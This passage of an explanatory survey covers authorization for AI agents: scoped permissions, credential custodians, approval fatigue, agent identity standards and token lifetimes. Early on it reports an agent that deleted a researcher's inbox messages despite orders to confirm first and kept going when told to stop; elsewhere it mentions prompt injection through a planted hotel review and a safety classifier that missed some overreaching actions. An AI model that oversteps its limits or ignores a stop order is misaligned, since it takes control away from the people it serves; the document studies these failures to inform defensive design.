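Conventional software then enforces the policy, so the language model helps write the rules but does not decide whether a later action complies with them. South and colleagues give several reasons for this division. A phrase like "private emails" means different things in different contexts, two instructions may conflict, and prompt injection can lead a model to ignore both. Plain-language prompts are also harder to audit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

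The translation can also introduce errors. According to *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), language models may invent users or resources, leave out critical conditions, or write a policy that is valid code but has the wrong meaning. A missing condition can be hard to notice because the agent still works normally under a policy that permits too much.

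*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model fills in a restricted intermediate format and a conventional compiler turns it into the policy. The remaining 31 errors were all misreadings rather than formatting errors. To catch them, the researchers had each policy translated back into ordinary language and compared with the original sentence. This check found 26 of the 31, or 24 when a model from a different family did the judging. The faulty policies it missed had dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. A hurried user would probably miss the same errors in the third step.

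Everyday instructions are likely to cause more trouble than the ones in some of these tests. Existing collections of written access rules don't include correct policies to compare against, so *AutoCedar* (2026) compiled 200 formal specifications into correct policies and had a language model rewrite each specification as an organization's requirement. Each of these requirements is therefore based on a complete set of conditions. Maya, who wanted to go on holiday, had no such set to work from when she gave her instruction.

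### Scoped, conditional and temporal delegation

Ibrahim and Li classify delegation by the limits attached to it. Full delegation has no limits, and they equate it with impersonation. Scoped delegation covers only some of the principal's actions or resources. Conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as when an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network. Temporal delegation is the special case where the condition is a time. They also describe delegation that the agent can pass on only a fixed number of times, and delegation that several people must approve.

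A principal can combine these limits. Maya's permission is scoped, because it covers one hotel and one calendar, and temporal, because it ends on 30 June. If she had added "only if I can cancel for free", it would also be conditional. Ibrahim and Li object that an ordinary token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if circumstances change. They propose checking conditions at each request, which requires someone trustworthy to supply the facts. For Maya's condition, the natural source is the hotel, which knows its own cancellation terms.

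### Choosing the narrowest scopes

Even when a service offers narrow scopes, somebody has to pick the right ones. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built *MiniScope* to do this automatically. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where the cost $c_v$ of a scope $v$ is the number of different calls it permits. If $x_v$ is 1 when MiniScope selects the scope and 0 when it does not, the problem is

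$$\text{minimize } \sum_v c_v x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \text{ permits } i} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every planned call } i.$$

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse result than choosing scopes for all the calls together, because one scope may cover several calls. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available calls can be authorized in more than one way. Scope names are also a poor guide to how much a scope permits. The scope for reading public events permits more kinds of call than the scope for reading events, although its name suggests that it is narrower.

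On made-up requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, MiniScope added 1–6% to running time. Zhu and colleagues tested how well language models could choose the scopes instead. Leading commercial models found the best answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. These models dated from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The researchers also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector, for instance, requested permissions covering 12 kinds of call when its advertised functions needed 5. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete events, although its interface only let users read them.

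A task may also have no single narrowest permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examines the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, a program can use a scope that permits 286 kinds of call, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that permits 565 across many more services. Neither set contains the other. A solver that counts calls, as MiniScope does, would select the first, though a cautious owner might well prefer the second. Xu found no single narrowest permission for 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its office and cloud services, but for only about 3% on Google's. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these figures do not show how often agents meet the problem in practice. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves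 the permission, which is sensible for a company's administrator but would be difficult for Maya.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a system for teams of agents inside an organization. The system chooses permissions from the wording of each request, before any agent starts planning. It uses a small model trained to match requests with descriptions of permissions, and grants the closest matches up to a fixed maximum. The table gives results for one set of test requests, with 1,217 permissions to choose from.

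| Maximum granted per request | Requests that got every permission they needed | Granted permissions that were unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

A task fails if one permission is missing, so an organization has a strong incentive to raise the maximum. No request in this test needed more than three permissions, so a maximum of ten left many spare. Veski and colleagues emphasize that CAPMAS still cuts unnecessary permissions by 99.5% compared with giving agents everything the user can do. That is a large improvement on a very bad practice, but three quarters of the permissions an agent receives are still unnecessary, at least until agents narrow them further when passing work on.

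CAPMAS also records some of the purpose that an ordinary scope leaves out. Suppose a manager asks for the average salary of a project's developers, and the personnel system can only return individual records. The agent needs broad permission to read salaries, which would also let it look up the chief executive's. CAPMAS writes the original request into the token, and a language model compares it with the action before the service responds. This again relies on a model's judgment, but only as a check in addition to fixed limits. Every agent that handles the token can also read the request.

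### Keeping the credential away from the agent

In MiniScope, a separate program called the credential custodian holds the credential for Maya's email account without giving it to the agent. The agent gets a session token that works only with the custodian, so leaking the token does not expose the credential. When the agent makes a call, the custodian checks it against the permissions Maya has granted and, if it passes, forwards it to the service with the credential attached. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter version, SUDP, in which the user approves a description of one operation and the custodian carries out only that operation.

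*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general case for withholding credentials, which is that nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable the agent is. The paper adds that companies gave permissions to broad roles, such as "accountant", because nobody could set up a human employee's access afresh for every task. An AI agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions each task needs. The argument is convincing as long as the agent does not come across a stray credential.

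A custodian does not help when the harmful call is one that the agent is allowed to make. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope cannot stop an attack that uses a permitted call with different details. If Maya's program may send email, someone could trick it into sending the wrong message to the wrong person. Tighter limits on recipients and amounts would help, but the agent would have to stop and ask more often.

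### When people approve without reading

The main objection to narrow limits is that they lead to more requests for approval, and people soon tire of them. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes this "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, its programming agent, which used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

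Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, so people may refuse more often in ordinary use. The test environment is a less likely explanation for the decline over a session, which is consistent with fatigue.

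One approach is to let people set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

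The third group, which set rules in advance, blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that decided on everything. It also blocked fewer than the group with the language model, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Setting a rule may have made people feel protected, though the study cannot establish this. Yan also assigned all the late recruits to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully randomized.

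Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, and a participant who accepted $12 travel insurance may have wanted it. The finding about "ask" is more useful for designing permissions. Rules reduce the number of decisions only when people are willing to commit to "allow" or "never", and most participants weren't. The rules still cut requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time over the short session.

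Another approach is to interrupt people only for high-stakes or irreversible steps. South and colleagues suggest fixed policies for routine cases and requests for approval in rare or sensitive ones. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, to block actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

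These limits work only if actions are sorted correctly. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that went further than the user wanted. Yan built a separate tool that reads the description of each of an agent's functions and decides which rule applies. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the functions it should have blocked. When the tool passed uncertain cases to the user, this fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%.

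How carefully people review a request also seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command, but people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't only reflect how carefully they review.

The hotel or payment service should enforce Maya's €600 ceiling as a fixed limit, with no button for approving more. Her program can compare prices and read reviews without approval. Before it books a room she cannot cancel, it should ask her once, showing the hotel, dates and total on a single screen.

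## Identifying the agent and the person behind it

Before a hotel can apply Maya's €600 limit, or refuse requests from her program after she withdraws permission, it has to know whose limit it is and which software is making the request. "Maya's travel agent" could mean several things. Maya is the principal, and the company that runs the program is its operator. The software is one version of the program together with the language model it uses. The running instance is the copy that started work on her booking on the morning of 10 June. The hotel might need to block any of these, depending on what has gone wrong.

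| What to block | A reason to block it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, the principal | A thief has taken over her account | Every other agent that acts for her |
| The operator | The company is fraudulent | The agents of all its customers |
| The software and model version | An update makes the program book the wrong dates | Every copy of that version, including copies doing harmless work |
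| The running instance | A planted sentence in a hotel review has misled it | Work the instance is doing for other people |

Maya's withdrawal at 10:00 applied to the program only when it acts for her. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) points out that one agent may act for many users at the same time, so blocking the instance could cut off other users too. The authorization server therefore has to record both Maya and the program, and whoever investigates the order afterwards will probably want the version and the instance as well.

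### What an OAuth client ID leaves out

OAuth already identifies a program by its client ID, which an authorization server assigns when a developer registers the software. Everyone who uses the travel program normally shares one client ID, and it stays the same when the operator installs an update or switches to another language model. If one copy of the program is comparing prices for Maya while another writes to her calendar, both present the same client ID. The authorization server can still connect each token to Maya because it holds her grant, but neither the server nor the hotel can tell from the client ID which version or copy made a request.

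The identifier also works only with the server that assigned it. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a client ID from Google, which means nothing at GitHub. This was tolerable when a developer could register on each service's website, but an AI agent may discover a service only in the middle of a task.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of two working groups at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. The groups discussed how imprecisely OAuth's assumptions about client identifiers have distinguished software from an instance of it.

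The Coalition for Secure AI proposes giving each agent its own short-lived identity, tied to facts that others can verify, such as a signature over its current code and model. Services would check these facts again at every critical operation. These checks would detect a change of model that a client ID conceals, but not prompt injection from a malicious web page, which leaves the code and model unchanged.

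### From AI system IDs to three tokens

The idea of a dedicated identifier for AI systems goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues. They focused less on permissions than on incidents, where an investigator may not know whom to investigate and nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, through which others could find information about the system, including any safety certifications, much as an aircraft's identifier can pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about all aircraft of that type. They thought IDs were most warranted where a system could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

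Such an ID identifies the agent but does not prove that Maya authorized it. Chan also worked with South and others on a design that adds this proof. It builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. The service that confirms the login, the OpenID Provider, issues a signed "ID token" with information about the user. The design keeps that token and adds two more.

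| Token | Contents |
|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about Maya from an ordinary login |
| Agent ID token | A unique identifier for the agent and, optionally, its documentation, capabilities, limitations and relationships to other AI systems |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the limits on the agent's authority, an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and optionally the agent's goal and an address for logs |

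The OpenID Provider signs the user ID token, and Maya signs the delegation token. The paper is less definite about who signs the agent ID token. The agent's owner controls its keys, and services verify the token through the OpenID Provider, where Maya has registered the agent. A vendor could complete that registration in the background when she creates the agent.

The delegation token can refer to the user ID token and the agent ID token by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. The hotel computes the hashes of the two ID tokens it has received and compares them with those in the delegation token. If someone has attached Maya's delegation to a different agent, the agent ID token's hash won't match. Nobody can fix the mismatch by editing the delegation token, because that would invalidate Maya's signature.

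The optional details about the agent could prevent mistakes unrelated to fraud. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's own credentials. The portal gives it a patient's whole record, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's description had included this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video. This only works if the description is accurate, and a signature shows who made it but not whether it is true.

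Maya's signature is the most valuable part of the design and probably the hardest to introduce. In ordinary OAuth, she clicks "approve" and the authorization server signs the token, so a dishonest or compromised server could fake her consent. A signature that only she can produce prevents this, but she then needs a private key, software that keeps it safe, and a way to recover when she loses her phone. Another problem is that ID tokens from a login often expire within an hour or so, whereas Maya's permission lasts 30 days. On 10 June, the hotel would be checking a delegation that refers to an ID token from 1 June, and standard software would reject that token as expired.

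### Naming Maya and the agent in one token

An older IETF standard, RFC 8693, fits both identities into a single token. The IETF published it in 2020 for ordinary services that call one another on a user's behalf. It applies to JSON Web Tokens, which are signed lists of statements called "claims". The token that the travel program obtained at 09:30 might contain these:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
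  "aud": "https://hotel.example",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-program" },
  "scope": "hotel_booking",
  "exp": 1781087400
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. The number after "exp" is the expiry time, 10:30 UTC on 10 June 2026, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. The "sub" claim, short for subject, names Maya because the authority is hers. The "act" claim, short for actor, names the program using it. Without "act", the hotel would see only Maya's identity, as it does when an agent logs in with her password.

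After the handover at 09:40, the sub-agent might present a token whose "act" claim has another inside it:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "booking-subagent",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-program" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. RFC 8693 makes the earlier actors informational only, so when the hotel decides whether to accept the order, it may consider the current actor and the token's top-level claims, such as the subject and the scope, but not the nested actors. If the hotel learned at 10:05 that attackers had taken over the travel program, it could record that the order had passed through the program, but under the standard it could not refuse the order because the program was among the nested actors. The authorization server is better placed to refuse because it can consider the whole chain before it issues a token to the sub-agent.

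RFC 8693 provides a place for the agent's identifier, but others have to supply a useful one. The standard also leaves open whether "travel-program" is the shared client ID, a particular version or a single running instance. Two servers may use the same name inside "act" for different programs, so the claim may need to include the issuer too.

### Who issues the identifier

One way to identify an agent comes from data centers, where companies have long needed to identify running software, or "workloads", without giving each piece a password. Under SPIFFE, a widely used standard for this, an identity server checks where and how a workload is running and gives it a short-lived credential with an identifier such as `spiffe://travel.example/booking`. In the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI agents. They describe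 an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) made from existing standards instead of a new protocol. Their employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and the login provider Okta.

IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by people behind the draft, explains that new proposals kept reinventing token formats and other basics. It mainly argues that agents are workloads, and that the existing standards needed to be combined more than they needed additions. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports that the draft's first version, from March 2026, gives each agent exactly one workload identifier and calls fixed API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". An IETF working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September with its own version, which gives AIMS a more official standing than competing individual proposals.

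Workload identity has two gaps. Hardt objects that SPIFFE and similar systems operate within one company's sphere of trust, so they don't help an agent that deals with outside services. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE can establish which machine or software container is running but not which model weights.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, addresses the first gap for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform has a separate signing identity for each customer account, and an outside service decides once whether to trust that identity. If it does, any agent in the account can exchange a statement signed by the platform for an access token. The agent's identifier is opaque, meaning nobody can learn anything by reading it, and the platform must never give it to another agent. If platforms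 reused identifiers, the one in a hotel's log of a June booking could belong by September to an agent that had nothing to do with the booking.

Two unrelated proposals are named AAuth. In Hardt's, an "agent provider" issues each running agent an identifier such as `aauth:planner.7f3c@vendor.example` and ties it to a signing key. The agent signs every request with that key. A service can verify the signature by looking up the provider's published keys, so the agent can use a new service without registering first. Maya could also choose a "person server" to represent her, which would collect her consent and confirm to the hotel that the agent acts for her.

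Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White proposed the other AAuth in 2025 for AI agents that people reach by telephone or text message. Because these agents can't show a login page, they ask the user for personal details and exchange them for an access token. The design mainly identifies the user. A language model that misheard or invented a date of birth could get access to a stranger's account, so the server has to check the details with particular care.

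Software vendors have also built registries. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, introduced in 2025, lists a company's agents in the same directory as its employees. An administrator creates a "blueprint" for a type of agent and uses it to create agent identities, and a human sponsor is responsible for each. The administrator can stop a single agent by disabling its identity, or every agent made from a blueprint by disabling the blueprint. This roughly separates the software from the instance, which a client ID does not do. But Maya is a private customer with no company directory, and the hotel has no reason to consult one.

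Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) don't need a registrar. The agent or its owner generates a pair of keys, derives an identifier from the public key, and proves control of it by signing with the private key. On its own, the identifier shows only that the same key holder has returned. Other information comes from verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by someone the third party trusts, such as a statement that a certain company operates the agent. Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents poorly because they can be copied and retired at machine speed on platforms that don't trust one another.

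They also assume that an attacker can create valid DIDs at almost no cost, which makes an identifier that anyone can verify less useful. The hotel still has to decide which credential issuers to trust. Credentials about the model may also be misleading, because an operator could register a hash of one model and then run another. To detect this, Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behavior over time with a recorded profile. However, a harmless update may also change an agent's behavior, and a single bad booking is over before any pattern appears.

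The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Who issues the identifier | Who can verify it | What happens when someone withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload identity and AIMS | The organization or platform that runs the agent | Services that trust that organization's keys | The issuer stops renewing the credential, and the last one soon expires |
| Hardt's AAuth | An agent provider, or the user for a self-hosted agent | Any service that looks up the provider's keys | The provider refuses new agent tokens and tells the person server; an old token should last 24 hours at most |
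| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | The authorization server, as for any OAuth client | Services that trust that server | The server stops issuing tokens to the agent |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The customer's Microsoft directory | Services that accept that directory's tokens | The directory refuses new tokens to one agent or to all those from a blueprint |
| DIDs with verifiable credentials | The agent or its owner; others issue the credentials | Anyone who can look up the DID and trusts the credential issuer | The issuer marks the credential as revoked in a registry, but the owner can create a new DID |

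Under Hardt's rule, the agent provider tells only the person server that an agent token has been withdrawn. A third party that relies on the agent's identity alone, such as a hotel, never consults the person server, so it could go on accepting the agent until the token expires.

To carry out Maya's 10:00 request, the server should use the agent's identifier to find the right grant, then cancel that grant. She didn't ask for any of these withdrawals. If the travel company runs one agent for thousands of customers, disabling its identifier because she changed her mind would interrupt all their bookings.

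### NIST's position

NIST, the US standards agency, is still mostly asking questions about agent identity. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asks how organizations might identify agents, what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that identity should be permanent or last only for a task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The project favors existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE over new ones. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. It therefore does not yet address the hotel's problem of an unfamiliar agent arriving from the internet.

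Fisher and Galluzzo take a firmer position in NIST's August blog post. They recommend that every agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. They consider existing standards a sound basis for companies but are less optimistic about consumers, because a business has little or no control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on credentials that link agents to a user's identity, but Fisher and Galluzzo describe that work as still at an early stage. Agents that run on someone's own computer are another weak point, because they often use the person's account and appear in no central register.

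The August post announced a sequel on the principles of durable agent design. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy, 2026) followed on 27 October. NIST also plans an online resource hub and formal publications.

### When an agent's identifier tracks its user

An identifier that helps a hotel hold an agent to account can also help companies track the person behind the agent. Flanagan points out that visits to several airline websites show that someone may be planning a trip, while her instructions to an agent could also reveal a medical condition the flight must accommodate, the maximum price she will pay and a job interview she is hiding from her employer. No single company in the transaction needs to know all of this. Flanagan worries that the information that services exchange to trust an agent could let them combine what each has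 learned about her.

Leaving Maya's name out of the token isn't enough to prevent this. If she is the only person who uses a particular instance, its identifier also identifies her. An opaque string like the one in Carleton's draft contains no personal details, but a hotel and a clinic that both receive it can still tell that they have the same customer.

Pairwise identifiers are the most practical reply. The issuer gives each service a different identifier for the same person. OpenID Connect already supports this, and one of the methods in its specification is

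$$\text{sub} = H(\text{service} \,\|\, \text{account} \,\|\, \text{salt}),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $\|$ means joining the pieces of text together, and the salt is a value that the issuer keeps secret. The hotel sees the same identifier each time Maya's agent returns, so it can recognize her and apply her limits. The airline sees a different one, and without the salt neither company can work out that the two belong together. The agent needs a pairwise identifier too, or the "act" claim will give away what the "sub" claim conceals.

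Hardt's AAuth lists the same idea, under the name "directed identifiers", among its privacy measures. It goes further by leaving the agent's identifier out of the tokens that reach the hotel whenever the person server vouches for Maya. The hotel still learns whom the agent acts for and, if it asks, what she consented to. This makes tracking harder, but it conflicts with Chan's original purpose, since a hotel that notices an agent misbehaving would need the person server's help to identify it. The person server also learns every service to which Maya's agent introduces her, because it issues a separate token for each one.

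Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Maya could act under a pseudonym, and an issuer that knew her real name could disclose it if a dispute reached a court. She could also have separate pseudonyms for separate parts of her life. South and colleagues suggest giving an assistant one credential for work and another for personal use, though mainly to stop it from using information from work documents in personal forms. A new pseudonym for every task would protect her best, but it would let a badly behaved agent return under a different name each time. The hotel could then only block the operator, which would also block all of the operator's other customers.

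Selective disclosure lets the agent reveal some statements in a credential and hide the rest. In one common method, the issuer combines each statement with its own random value, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To prove that Maya is over 18, the agent sends the signed list with only that statement and its random value. The hotel recomputes one hash, finds it in the list and learns nothing about her address. But two services that receive the same signed list can use it to match their records. Issuers can avoid this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials, though this takes more work. South and colleagues note that verifiable credentials need extra engineering for functions that OpenID Connect already provides, including revocation.

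How much this protects Maya depends on the task. Her program can compare prices at twenty hotels under twenty pseudonyms, and none of the hotels needs to know who she is. But the hotel it books will require a guest's name and a payment, which are much easier to match with other companies' records than an agent's identifier is.

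## How long an agent's access should last

Identifying an agent lets a server find the right grant to cancel, but somebody first has to notice a reason to cancel it. An expiry date ends the agent's access even if nobody notices one. If Maya forgets about the travel program, or never learns that a thief has copied its credentials, its access still ends on 30 June.

### Three lifetimes

Maya's program has a 60-minute access token and a refresh token that may last for weeks or months. Only the end date of her grant limits how long the program can keep renewing its access.

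A one-hour access token gives some protection. A thief who steals only that token can use it for an hour at most, and once Maya withdraws the grant, the server can refuse to issue another. But if nobody withdraws the grant, the program can renew its token about 700 times between 1 and 30 June, and with no end date, this could go on for years. A stolen refresh token is therefore much more useful to a thief than a stolen access token. The IETF warns in RFC 9700, its security guidance for OAuth, that a refresh token represents everything the user allowed that program to do.

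*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives 15 to 60 minutes as the usual lifetime of an OAuth access token. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for Entra gave a longer default of 60 to 90 minutes for access tokens, and 90 days for most refresh tokens. For apps acting on a user's behalf, GitHub's access tokens lasted eight hours and its refresh tokens six months. Google's access tokens lasted about an hour, and its refresh tokens generally had no fixed end date but lapsed after six months without use. A program that renewed its tokens regularly could keep its access at all three companies indefinitely, unless something else ended it, such as the user removing the app.

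A program may have no way to check whether its refresh token or the user's authorization is about to expire. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft extension to OAuth, would have the server report when each expires. The travel program could then ask Maya to extend its access before 30 June instead of failing halfway through a job.

### What a shorter lifetime costs

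Suppose a hotel accepts an access token until it expires and never rechecks the grant. If the token lasts $L$ seconds and Maya withdraws her permission at a random moment in that time, the token stays usable for $L/2$ seconds on average and $L$ at most. Each active agent also has to renew its token every $L$ seconds, so $N$ agents send the authorization server $N/L$ renewals per second. The figures for one million agents are as follows.

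| Token lifetime | Average time usable after withdrawal | Longest time usable after withdrawal | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3,333 |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 278 |

Multiplying the average delay by the renewal rate gives

$$\frac{L}{2} \times \frac{N}{L} = \frac{N}{2},$$

which does not depend on $L$. Cutting the delay to a twelfth always means twelve times as many renewals.

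Maya withdrew her permission halfway through a 60-minute token, so the token stayed valid for another 30 minutes, which is the average delay. With five-minute tokens, the last one would have expired by 10:05, and the hotel would have refused the 10:12 order.

A large provider can probably handle 3,333 renewals a second. Deochake ran more than 18,000 complete authentications a second on one desktop-class machine, although a real renewal also has to look up the grant. Dependence on the renewal server may be a bigger problem. If renewals are evenly spread and the server fails for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens loses access, but only about a sixth of those with 60-minute tokens do. Renewals also slow the work down. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five-minute tokens as one way to make revocation effective,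 but only where agents can finish their transactions quickly.

### Why web certificates are getting shorter

Website certificates have long involved this choice. When someone visits a website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. The company that issued it, called a certificate authority, can revoke it if the key is stolen or the address changes hands, and browsers can check whether it has. In April 2025, the industry body that sets the rules voted to rely more on expiry instead.

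The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime of a public certificate from 398 days to 47 in three steps. The current limit of 200 days took effect on 15 March 2026 (DigiCert, *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*). The limit drops to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported the change, as did 25 of the 30 certificate authorities. The other five abstained.

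The Forum's main complaint about revocation is that it depends on too many parties. The authority must revoke the certificate promptly, which it doesn't always do, even when the rules set a deadline. The browser must then reach a status service that the website doesn't control. A single page may load content from dozens of addresses, and each lookup can time out or delay the page. Lookups also raise privacy concerns. The browser can enforce an expiry date just by comparing it with the clock, which the Forum calls "incredibly reliable".

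Frequent renewal achieves little if the issuer relies on old information, so the ballot also cuts how long a certificate authority may reuse an earlier check that a customer controls a web address, from 398 days to 10. For the same reason, an authorization server should look up Maya's grant each time the program renews its token, not just check that the refresh token is genuine.

This experience is good evidence that expiry works better than revocation when billions of browsers would have to do the checking, but it is weaker evidence about AI agents. A hotel accepting one order can do a status check much more easily than a browser loading a page can. The time scales are also very different, since even a 47-day certificate would outlast Maya's entire grant. And the Forum has kept revocation, which it describes as complementary to shorter lifetimes.

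### Replacing the refresh token at every use

Short access tokens don't help if a thief has the refresh token. One defense is refresh-token rotation, which RFC 9700 describes as follows.

1. The program presents its refresh token and receives a new access token and a new refresh token.
2. The server cancels the old refresh token but remembers which grant it belonged to.
3. If a thief has copied the refresh token, the thief and the program will eventually both try to use it, and whoever comes second presents a canceled one.
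4. The server can't tell which of them is the thief, so it cancels the current refresh token too. The real program has to ask the user for permission again.

A "public client" is a program that cannot keep a secret, such as an app on the user's own phone. For these programs, the IETF requires refresh tokens to be either rotated or tied to a key the program holds. Django OAuth Toolkit, a library for building authorization servers, goes further and turns rotation on by default, according to its documentation page *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice*.

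Rotation detects a copied token only if both the thief and the legitimate program use it. If Maya stopped using the travel program after her trip, a thief could keep renewing access undetected. Rotation can also raise false alarms. If a network failure prevents the server's reply from arriving, the program may try again with its old token and be mistaken for a thief. A person at a keyboard can log in again, but an agent working overnight has to stop until its principal wakes up and logs in.

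The IETF also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity. This works for an app that someone has stopped opening. But an AI agent that checks hotel prices every hour is never inactive, even if its principal forgot about it months ago, so its grant also needs a fixed end date.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake's design cuts the delay to under a minute without sending every agent back to the authorization server. A parent agent signs a short, time-stamped message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds and sends it to its sub-agents. A sub-agent has to include a recent heartbeat in each request. The service checks it using a key it already holds and its own clock, and rejects any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old. If the operator shuts down the parent, the time $W$ for which its sub-agents can still act is limited to

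$$W \le 30 + 10 + \epsilon \text{ seconds},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the clocks. One signature every ten seconds serves all the sub-agents, so the load of $N/L$ renewals disappears, though somebody still has to deliver the heartbeats.

Deochake tested this with five agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and shut down the agent directing them. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the five made another 175 calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, under settings that limited the delay to 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but this compares 40 seconds with an hour. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

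However, honest agents lose access when heartbeats go missing. In a simulation where the network dropped 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests under the 30-second limit and 1.11% under a 10-second limit.

A heartbeat shows that the parent is running, but not whether the principal still agrees. If the travel program produces the heartbeats, Maya's withdrawal at 10:00 doesn't affect the sub-agent until the program detects it and stops. Having the authorization server produce them would be safer, because that is where she withdraws her permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the simpler precaution of putting a time limit on the sub-agents themselves, so that they shut down if they lose their parent.

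### Fast agents and limits on use

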